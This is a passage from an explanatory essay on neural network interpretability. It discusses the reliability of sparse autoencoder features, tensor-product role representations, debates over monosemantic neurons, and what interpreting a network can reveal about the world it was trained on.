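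Removal can also make a component look more important than it is. Zebra finches stop singing properly as soon as researchers silence a certain region of the brain, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions downstream, so its effects went beyond the loss of the region's own function. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the operation they think a component performs, and then predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with the J-lens when they checked how early in the network each swap took effect.

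Even when we know what each component does, we may not know how the components depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, the activity of neurons in both halves of its motor cortex predicts the movement. The halves might maintain the plan separately, or they might depend on each other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Either half can therefore hold the plan, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. Neither intervention alone could have shown this, because the evidence is the difference between their results.

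Finally, Hu and colleagues ask what stays the same when conditions change. In language models, the algorithm that a circuit carries out is often fairly consistent across training stages and model sizes, while the components that carry it out differ. A claim about one attention head may therefore fail in another model even though the claim about the algorithm holds. Such a result can lead a researcher to reconsider her original choice of unit.

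Stability is valuable evidence, but a method can produce the same artefact every time, and this matters for SAEs. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions on every run over the same activations, whether or not the network uses them. A finding therefore needs to pass tests that would expose an artefact, such as running the method from a different starting point or on a network that has learned nothing.

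### SAE features under test

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and text, varying only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one MLP block of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two sets of text and several SAE designs. SAEs with the older penalty on feature strengths agreed better with one another than newer ones that keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way, but that its dictionary shouldn't be treated as the list of features the model really uses.

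The way SAEs are trained causes another problem, which David Chanin and colleagues named *feature absorption* in *A Is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by a direction *p* and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction *c*, both of length 1. When the model reads "short", its activation is *p* + *c*. An SAE with *p* and *c* in its dictionary rebuilds this activation with two features, at a total strength of 2. If the SAE replaced *c* with the direction halfway between them, (*p* + *c*)/√2, it could rebuild the activation exactly with that one feature, at a strength of about 1.41. The training loss penalizes total feature strength, so it is lower for the second dictionary.

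The SAE's feature *p* still activates on other words that start with S, so a researcher who looks at its strongest examples will see only such words and label it "starts with S". That label is wrong about "short", on which the feature does not activate. Chanin and colleagues found failures of this kind in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models, and showed that they arise when one concept includes another, as "starts with S" includes "short". The network in the example represents both concepts, and the gap in the feature comes entirely from the SAE.

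The most difficult result for SAEs to explain away comes from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on such transformers, then had language models label the features and score the labels, as described earlier. The features scored about as well as those from trained transformers. One plausible reason is that random weights preserve some of the structure of the text. A given word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so its activations tend to be similar even with random weights, and an SAE can find a feature for that word.

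A feature with a clear, accurate label may reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned. Features from trained networks can still be meaningful, since two networks can get the same score for different reasons. But the score is not evidence of a learned concept without a comparison, such as the one McGrath and colleagues made by also testing AlphaZero's network before training.

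### Replies on behalf of SAEs

One reply is that the instability affects individual features more than what they jointly describe. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that SAEs from separate training runs can have different features that span the same subspaces. A subspace is the set of all points that a group of directions can reach in combination. On a sheet of paper, a horizontal and a vertical arrow can together reach every point, and so can the same arrows rotated 45 degrees, even though the two pairs share no direction. If a network stores several related concepts in such a plane, separate SAEs may find the same plane but divide it differently. The instability would then cast doubt on the claim that one feature is the concept of irony, for example, but not on the claim that the network represents that family of concepts somewhere.

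Researchers have also designed SAEs that vary less between runs. The *archetypal SAE*, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for networks that process images, requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. This rules out many directions on which separate runs would otherwise disagree. However, greater stability supports a claim about the network only if there is some reason to think the constraint reflects how the network stores its concepts. Using the same random seed for every run would also produce identical dictionaries, but their agreement would not be evidence about the network.

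Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more ambitious reply. They start from the assumption behind SAEs, that an activation *f*(*x*) for a text *x* is a sum of directions:

*f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*)

Each column of *A* is the direction of one *atomic feature*, and *z*(*x*) lists how strongly each feature is active. There are *M* features in all, but at most *K* are active for any one text. Suppose the texts cover the combinations of features richly enough, and the directions are not too close to one another. Peng and colleagues prove that any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must then use at least *K* active features for some text, or at least 2*K* if it has fewer than *M* features in total.

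They illustrate the idea with a person who looks out of a window at a tree beside a sidewalk. She could invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves effort as long as the view never changes. But to describe a tree in a field, she would need something like "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for the tree and the sidewalk. If she sees a wide enough variety of scenes, she will tend to use "tree" and "sidewalk" instead.

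In practice, an SAE is much smaller than *M* and is trained on only some kinds of text. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it should still recover the features that are most common in its training data, and that larger SAEs should recover more of them. This would explain why SAEs differ, and it leads to testable predictions. They checked these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

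If small SAEs find the most common atomic features, larger ones should find them too. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on two different kinds of text should also share the features common in both. Across pairs of five text collections, 26 to 59% of features matched. For directions from principal component analysis, the match rate was mostly zero and never above 15%.

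As SAEs grow, several narrower features often replace a broad one. Many researchers had taken this to mean that there is no right level of detail. Peng and colleagues also used the theory to predict that the broad feature should return in a large enough SAE, alongside the narrow ones. In three hierarchies (word beginnings, places and biological species), the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features faded at intermediate sizes and then came back.

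Peng and colleagues measured something different from Paulo and Belrose, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Peng and colleagues started with small dictionaries, which according to their theory hold the most common features, and looked for matches in larger ones. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries with each other, and most features in a large dictionary are rare. Common features may be stable while rare ones depend on the seed. The studies also used different types of model, and Peng and colleagues' two embedding models are a narrow basis for a theory of language models in general. Even in those two models, 41 to 74% of features had no match between collections of text. The theory also requires the number of active features to be set appropriately, which is difficult when nobody knows *K*.

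A match between two dictionaries shows that a feature doesn't depend on one run or one size of SAE, but not that the model uses it. The results on random transformers are a reason for caution, since features that come from the text itself might well match across SAEs too.

### Testing a structure by replacing it

SAEs also don't capture which role each concept plays. If an activation is only a sum of concepts, then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" should produce the same activation, because the order of a sum makes no difference. But a language model must somehow represent which animal does the chasing. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a method called DISCOVER to test one proposal about how networks do this.

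The proposal, which Paul Smolensky published in 1990, divides a structure into *fillers* and *roles*. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. Each filler has a list of numbers *f*, and each role has a list *r*. The *tensor product* *f* ⊗ *r* multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a table that stands for that filler in that role. The network's representation of the whole structure is then

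*E* = *W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

*W* and *b* stretch, turn and shift the sum of the tables for all the pairs. In a simple case, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without *W* and *b*, "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1) and "AC" becomes (1, 3), so the sum now preserves the order.

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to reverse lists of letters. Each network's encoder turned the list into a single vector, and its decoder turned that vector into the reversed list. The researchers then fitted the equation to the encoder's vectors and fed the equation's output to the decoder in place of those vectors. If the decoder still produced the whole list correctly, the equation had captured everything the decoder needed. This worked at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks when the roles gave each letter's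 position from both ends of the list. It worked very poorly when every letter had the same role, which discards the order.

McCoy and colleagues extended the test to four types of network and three tasks. The equation with positions from both ends averaged 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations and over 99% in the rest. As a control, they tried a scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours. It did worse, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21 and so many more adjustable numbers, which suggests that the success doesn't come just from a flexible equation. As a second control, they trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. For these networks, the version without order worked well. DISCOVER can thus show that a network lacks a structure, which the automated scores for SAE features failed to do with random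 transformers.

McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to seven large language models and found that the same type of equation closely approximated the models' representations. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b in most detail, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, and edited its representations. One can change a filler by subtracting the part of the sum for the old filler in its role and adding the part for the new one. An edit to "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

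The popular-science site Techno-Science describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the sum −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14. When they replaced the model's representation of 3 with that of 8, it answered −34, the correct answer for −2 + 8 × −4. The site reports that they tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and that the answer changed as expected in 90.3% of cases on average.

These edits are much stronger evidence than a probe, which might read "clever" and "subject" from an activation that the model ignores. Here the researchers predicted a specific new answer, which the model would be unlikely to give by accident. They also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. We would have no reason to expect this if the model stored every pair of word and role separately.

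McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their equation captures the information the network relies on but may include more. A network that tracks positions only from the left would also fit an equation with positions from both ends, since the equation could ignore half of its roles. The researchers have to propose the fillers and roles themselves, so DISCOVER tests a guess about a network's concepts and doesn't find new ones. They also don't claim that networks calculate tensor products. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, they have strong evidence that the model uses this information, but much less evidence about the mechanism that builds it.

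### Do neurons already have single meanings?

SAEs and DISCOVER both fit a second model to the network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers can often do without one. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers behind "Zoom In". He now believes that the main evidence "Zoom In" gave for polysemantic neurons and superposition was a misreading. He calls his 2026 essay a working hypothesis.

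Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The explanation thus covers more than the cases that prompted it, and also predicts which animals should fail to excite the neuron. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

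Cammarata also reinterprets the car feature that "Zoom In" described as spreading over several dog neurons. He writes that no later neuron recovers the car feature from this combination. If so, the original researchers mistook information that was present for information the network used. One wrong example doesn't refute superposition, which other researchers have deliberately produced in small networks. But this was the only circuit of its type that "Zoom In" showed, and he knows of no other in the literature.

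Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation* instead of superposition, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings look unrelated if you haven't seen the steps between them. He also trained versions of the image network over a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most.

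His main figure for language models comes from the open model Qwen3-32B. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides, or "poles", separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary and says the number depends on how far one looks into weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

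Some commentators compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. The older one came from a different model, GPT-2 XL, and different tools. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference, though a more generous standard for "one meaning" could explain part of it.

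Critics dispute that standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. A resourceful person can usually think of something that any two things share, so a unifying description is worth little until it predicts what the neuron will do next.

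Cammarata's colleagues have since tested predictions of this sort. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom related to a given neuron. A neuron described as detecting Colorado should also stay inactive for Utah, just as the protein feature for zinc sites had to stay inactive for other histidines.

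Another of their tests is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activity with values that a language model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% as much damage as the best such replacement could have. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%, which somewhat supports Cammarata's practice of concentrating on strong activations. But they acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, and all its authors work at Goodfire, so it isn't an independent check.

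Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This weakens one reason for preferring SAEs, but sparse features aren't necessarily meaningful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases.

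Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others without ever contributing both together. Their result supports Cammarata's view that neurons are more readable than most researchers had thought, but not his figure of 90%.

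Even correct labels for most neurons would leave much of a network unexplained. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted by Newsroom America, estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when another neuron, such as one for socks, is also active. A list of what each neuron detects would not reveal such combined effects.

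## When a network's concept tells us about the world

When researchers find a concept in a network, show that the network uses it, and rule out the likely artefacts, they learn something about the network but may learn nothing about the subject of its training data. Whether they also learn about that subject depends on what it means for a network to "represent" something, and researchers use that word in two ways.

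### Two senses of representation

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, by the philosopher Eamon Duede (2023), distinguishes two senses of "representation". A *functional representation* is an internal state that helps produce a system's behaviour. Neuroscientists and AI researchers usually have this sense in mind. The "spider" direction that Gurnee and colleagues swapped for "ant" is an example, because the model used it to work out a number of legs. A *relational representation* is a part of a model that corresponds to a part of the thing modelled, as a line on a map corresponds to a road. Philosophers of science usually mean this when they discuss whether a scientific model represents its *target*, the thing or process that scientists use it to study.

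Duede also drew the distinction between model-directed and world-directed interpretation. He thinks people often move, without noticing, from studying how a network works to treating its parts as information about the target.

His example is a network that Jha and colleagues trained to predict a material's formation enthalpy, the heat a compound releases or absorbs as it forms from its elements. They found that the first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They concluded that such networks can learn "essential domain knowledge". The groupings are facts about the network's activations, and showing that the layers hold knowledge of chemistry takes a further argument.

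### An argument from prediction to knowledge

We can set out that argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network predicts its target well.
2. The best explanation of this success is that parts of the network correspond to parts of the target.
3. Researchers can find the correspondence by interpreting the network.
4. Therefore, researchers can gain knowledge of the target by interpreting the network.

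The argument resembles the "no miracles" argument about science, which holds that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least approximately true. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. They conclude that these systems' success is a reason to think that the systems accurately represent critical aspects of their targets.

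### What a network is good at predicting

A network's accuracy is always its accuracy on data from some source. Training aims to reduce the average loss

*R*(*f*) = E₍*X*,*Y*₎∼*P* [*L*(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Here *f* is the network, *X* is an input, *Y* is the right answer, and *L* is the loss on one example. E is the average over examples from a source *P*. For an image classifier, *P* is a supply of labelled photographs, so the formula concerns animals only as they appear in those photographs.

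Duede uses the example of a network that classifies photographs of eagles. A map of the pixels that matter most to its answer might highlight the beak, the eyes and the white head, or it might highlight the background, because wildlife photographs tend to have blurred backgrounds. Suppose half of a collection shows eagles, and the background is blurred in 90% of the eagle photographs and 10% of the others. A network that answers "eagle" whenever it detects blur will be right 90% of the time, including on photographs from the collection that it has never processed. On photographs from a fixed camera that keeps everything in focus, it will never answer "eagle", so its accuracy will fall to 50% if half of them show eagles.

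Suppose a researcher correctly reports that a network relies on blurred backgrounds to recognize eagles. She has learned something about the network and about wildlife photographs, but nothing about eagles, since an eagle photographed against a sharp background is still an eagle. Better interpretability tools wouldn't help, because her interpretation is already correct.

Shortcuts like this are common. Duede cites Carter and colleagues, who found that image networks trained on popular benchmarks often found strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no meaningful content. The usual test on held-out images doesn't expose these shortcuts, because those images share the training images' statistical quirks. Success on the training examples is even weaker evidence. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues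 in which networks learned to fit random labels perfectly, although random labels have no pattern to learn. The premise that a network predicts its target is therefore safe only if researchers have tested the network under conditions where the likely shortcuts would fail.

### From successful predictions to matching parts

Even a network that passes such tests might have no parts that match parts of its target. The earlier example gave two ways to add the whole numbers from 1 to 4, and either could count the blocks in a pile built from rows of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The running total of 1, 3, 6 and 10 matches the number of blocks in the pile after each row is added. The other method multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves it. It also gives 10, but the pile never contains 20 blocks. In a network that used this method, the 20 would be a functional representation but not a relational one.

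A successful prediction can also run in the opposite direction to the explanation. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall a standard example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the length of its shadow. Both calculations are equally reliable, but the shadow's length doesn't explain why the pole is as tall as it is.

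Duede places models on a scale. In a *fine-grained* model, scientists can say what most of the parts represent in the system being modelled. In a simple formula for house prices, for example, one number might be the amount that each extra room adds. In a *highly idealised* model, scientists can't do this for many of the parts. For example, physicists have modelled flowing liquids with lattice gas automata, in which time moves in steps and everything sits on a flat grid. These models reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, even though real water has no such grid.

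Networks belong somewhere on this scale, because their inputs and outputs stand for things such as a person's height in centimetres. The disagreement is about the layers in between. People who think those layers are fine-grained often appeal to composition, the idea that each layer builds more abstract concepts out of simpler ones. Duede agrees that each layer transforms the output of the previous one, but denies that this makes the layers' contents meaningful. He compares the process to photographing a painting of an orchard, then painting the photograph, and so on. Some information about the orchard may survive, but each picture is a picture of the one before it. In networks, even that information is fragile. Changing an image in a way no human would notice can make a network assign high confidence to an absurd answer.

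He also does not accept the argument that networks must build up concepts because the visual cortex does. The visual cortex sends about ten times as much information backwards as forwards, but these image networks send none backwards. He likens the argument to saying that planes can fly because birds also have wings.

Another argument is that a network's concepts may be fine-grained but hard to find because its coding is distributed, with each concept involving many neurons and each neuron involved in many concepts. Duede replies that this assumes the concepts are there. If every weight contributes to every concept, then adding one training example, or just training the network again, changes what every neuron contributes, so what a neuron seemed to mean would depend on the particular training run.

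This reply works better against claims about single neurons than against claims about directions, since a direction can represent a concept that no single neuron does. Later experiments also count against the extreme view that everything in a network depends on everything else. When McCoy and colleagues edited the role of one word in a sentence, a language model behaved as if it had read the edited sentence. But such results concern how a network organises its information, and leave open whether that organisation matches anything outside the network.

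Duede concludes that, in general, we have no good reason to think that networks are fine-grained representations, and that scientists should treat them as highly idealised models. The abstract of the first version drew attention to the "idealized nature" of these representations, which Duede changed to their "global relational nature" in a 2025 revision. He allows that a particular network might match its target part by part, but argues that researchers who claim such a match must give reasons that don't assume it.

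We have such a reason for the enthalpy network. Chemists established the periodic table long before anyone trained a neural network, so the first layer's groups do correspond to something real. However, the evidence for this comes from that earlier work in chemistry.

### What interpretation can find

Interpretability researchers usually examine only the network's side of the correspondence between its concepts and the world. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that probes and activation patching are in this sense "directed at the wrong target". Researchers can use these methods to show that a network uses information about some feature of the world and that the information improves its predictions. That explains what the network does, but it doesn't by itself give people a model from which they can draw sound conclusions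 about the world.

The methods also favour correspondences that people already know, since researchers must define a concept before they probe for it, and they name an SAE feature after what they recognise in its examples. A feature that matches nothing familiar might reflect an undiscovered fact, a shortcut like the blurred background, or an artefact of the SAE. Researchers might rule out an artefact by studying the network further, but they must study the target to distinguish a discovery from a shortcut.

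### What language models are about

The argument is harder to apply to language models, because it is unclear whether their target is what people write, what they think, or the world they write about. For example, the movement of a matador's cape provokes bulls, but many people believe the colour red does. Suppose a language model's feature for anger becomes active when a text mentions a bull and something red. This would be good evidence about what people write, but weaker evidence about what they think, since people say "like a red rag to a bull" without believing that red enrages bulls. It would be misleading evidence about bulls themselves.

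Ruyant (2025) argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers construct. On this view, the models do not directly represent the world, nor do they represent the structure of natural languages. If this is right, someone who studies a language model's concepts learns mainly about the kind of text its makers wanted.

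In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that an internal state can be about something in the world if training selected it for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. This can happen through preference fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If people prefer true answers, states that track the facts will help the model to succeed. Training on text alone may also be enough in limited domains, where the best way to predict the data is to track whatever produced it. For example, keeping track of the board helps a model to continue a written record of a chess game. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model does not need cameras or a robot body to represent the world, and that having them is not enough, because a model that takes in images might represent only patterns of pixels.

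Even if they are right, a state can be about bulls and still be wrong about them, just as a bad portrait of someone is still a portrait of that person. Preference fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem, because people reward the answers they believe, and many of them believe that red enrages bulls. Freeborn recommends first determining whether a language model understands human language, and then whether this gives it an understanding of the world. He thinks people have confused the debate by treating the two questions as one, although each needs its own kind of evidence.

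### Learning from idealised and opaque models

Scientists often learn from models that don't closely resemble their targets. Physicists learned much about gases from a model in which molecules have no size and do not attract one another. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that networks used in science work like highly idealised "toy models" of this sort, and can succeed for similar reasons. Her view of how little networks resemble their targets is close to Duede's, but she is more optimistic about what scientists can learn from them.

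In other work, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's hidden inner details. Suppose one network diagnoses skin cancer from photographs of moles, and another predicts from photographs of faces who will repay a loan. Doctors have independent evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so they can learn from the first network without knowing all its workings. Nobody has comparable evidence linking faces to loan repayment. Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, a network offers only a *how-possibly explanation*, an account of how something could come about.

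Other philosophers question the comparison with toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, instead compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in observations without describing what produces it. A tide table based on past records, for example, can predict high water without any reference to the moon. Kieval points out that physicists who use a toy model decide what its parts stand for and then reason with those parts. People who use a network usually just run it and accept the output as a claim about the target.

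Scientists can also use a network to look for ideas and then justify them by other means. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, where they show that it is true. One of his examples concerns mathematical knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some invariants are geometric and others algebraic, and a group of researchers suspected that the two kinds were connected.

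Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic invariant called the signature from a knot's geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which suggested that the signature and the geometric invariants were connected. The researchers then calculated how strongly the network's loss depended on each input. The three inputs that mattered most were the longitudinal translation λ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, which is a complex number. The mathematicians among them used these to define a new quantity called the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it relates to the signature.

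A mathematical proof justifies a result like this, and the proof doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or on anyone's understanding of its layers. A misleading network would have wasted the mathematicians' time, but it would not have led them to accept a false theorem. The example supports a limited use of interpretation, because the researchers asked which inputs mattered and already knew what each input meant. They did not need to decide what a pattern in a middle layer stood for.

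Freeborn argues that networks themselves often achieve a kind of understanding. By his definition, a system understands a property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target by stable rules, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a system that has only memorised its data has none.

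However, he thinks that this understanding usually falls short of the scientific ideal. His *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that a network's internal variables tend not to line up with the natural variables of the target, and that its competence is split among many pieces that each work locally. A network built with ReLU, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, computes a function of flat pieces joined at their edges. On each piece,

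*f*(*x*) = *A*ₖ*x* + *b*ₖ

where *A*ₖ and *b*ₖ are fixed numbers for piece *k*. Suppose the target is *y* = *x*², and a network approximates it with the line *y* = *x* from 0 to 1 and the line *y* = 3*x* − 2 from 1 to 2. At *x* = 1.5 it gives 2.5, which is close to the true value of 2.25. If the second line continues to *x* = 4, it gives 10 when the answer is 16. A researcher who read this network correctly would find slopes of 1 and 3 and the point where they meet, but no squaring.

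The network in this example would have some understanding by Freeborn's standard, because its two lines are a short description that predicts well within a range. But someone who studied it would still have to work out the rule that the lines approximate. A network can therefore track a real regularity without containing it in a form people can read directly.

### Building explanations into training

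If ordinary training doesn't reliably produce parts that match the world, engineers could try to make such parts more likely by using scientific knowledge of the target to design the network's layout, as Kieval proposes. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, so engineers can design a network whose predicted energy cannot change when the molecule rotates. He argues that well-chosen constraints give scientists some reason to believe that the network's internal representations track real structure, though later evidence could overturn that reason. The reason comes from existing theory, so it is strongest in fields where scientists already know a lot.

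Posner and colleagues also want to change what training rewards. They argue that interpretability research "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and point to its mixed record in science. They cite protein models with recognisable biological features, but also a network that predicted planets' orbits without learning Newton's mechanics. They see the main problem in such failures as the network never having learned the mechanism, so no method of interpretation could have found it. They conclude that training must encourage explanatory structure, because researchers cannot simply extract it afterwards.

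A proof shows that, without further assumptions, no method can be sure of recovering the separate factors behind a set of observations, because infinitely many representations fit the observations equally well. Researchers who look for equations in data have the same difficulty. Both *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) fit the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) perfectly, but at *x* = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 9. Researchers usually deal with this by preferring simpler equations.

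Posner and colleagues would apply a similar preference to a whole network, in a design they call a *Mechanistic World Model*. Its basic unit is a mechanism,

*m* = (*V*, *f*)

where *V* is a set of things and their properties and *f* is the way they change or affect one another. For a spring, *V* could contain the stretch and the force, and *f* the rule that force is proportional to stretch. The same mechanism could then serve in a model of a car's suspension and in a model of a mattress. Training would favour a small collection of mechanisms that the network can reuse and combine in many systems, so that explanatory structure develops along with the ability to predict.

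This design is a proposal, and Posner and colleagues say it is still an open question whether larger networks with more data would develop the same abilities without it. A network could also learn a compact, reusable mechanism that is wrong, just as scientists have believed simple theories that later failed. The proposal allows for this by requiring the system to suggest experiments that would distinguish between competing explanations.

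### Discovery within and beyond the model

Hu and colleagues describe two senses in which interpretability can be a science of discovery. In the first, the network is the object of study, and learning how it represents information and produces its behaviour is itself a discovery. Finding that the eagle classifier uses blurred backgrounds would be a discovery in this sense, although we would learn nothing about eagles from it.

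In the second sense, researchers use a network to learn about something else (the target). Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in the network is then only a hypothesis about the target, because the network may use a different process from the one that generated its training data. Careful work on the network still has scientific value, because a more precise description of its mechanism lets researchers make more precise predictions to test outside it. They might test these predictions with new datasets, behavioural experiments, interventions or measurements of the target. The tests should not depend on the interpretability analysis or, where possible, on the network at all.

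A test's value depends on whether it could fail if the hypothesis were false. Suppose researchers suspect that a blurred background is a sign of an eagle. More photographs from the same collection would seem to confirm this, but photographs from a fixed camera could refute it. A second network trained on the original collection would add little evidence, because it could easily learn the same shortcut.

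## Whether separately trained networks form the same concepts

Some researchers argue that separately trained networks form similar concepts, and that the best explanation is structure in the world that any network must capture to predict well. Agreement among many networks with different data and designs is stronger evidence for this than agreement between two networks that share a training set. If these researchers are right, the shared concepts reflect that structure, and people could learn about the world by finding out which concepts recur.

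In 2020, "Zoom In" offered only anecdotal evidence that features recur across networks. Researchers now have much more evidence, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites shared representations as one sign that such a theory is emerging. But how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used.

### Measuring similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and compare which inputs each network represents as alike. They can't simply match the networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons or spread a concept over them differently. Matching SAE features is no easier, because separate SAEs often learn different features even from the same network.

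A common measure is *neighbour overlap*. For each item *i*, researchers find the *k* items whose activations are closest to it in network A, written *N*ₐ(*i*), and do the same for network B. The score is the average over all items of

|*N*ₐ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵦ(*i*)| / *k*

which is the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. As a small example, let each network represent five items by a single number. Network A puts a cat at 0, a dog at 1, a wolf at 3, a car at 10 and a bus at 12. Network B puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 4, the cat at 5, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

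| Item | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, car | 1/2 |
| Dog | cat, wolf | cat, car | 1/2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2/2 |
| Car | bus, wolf | bus, cat | 1/2 |
| Bus | car, wolf | car, cat | 1/2 |

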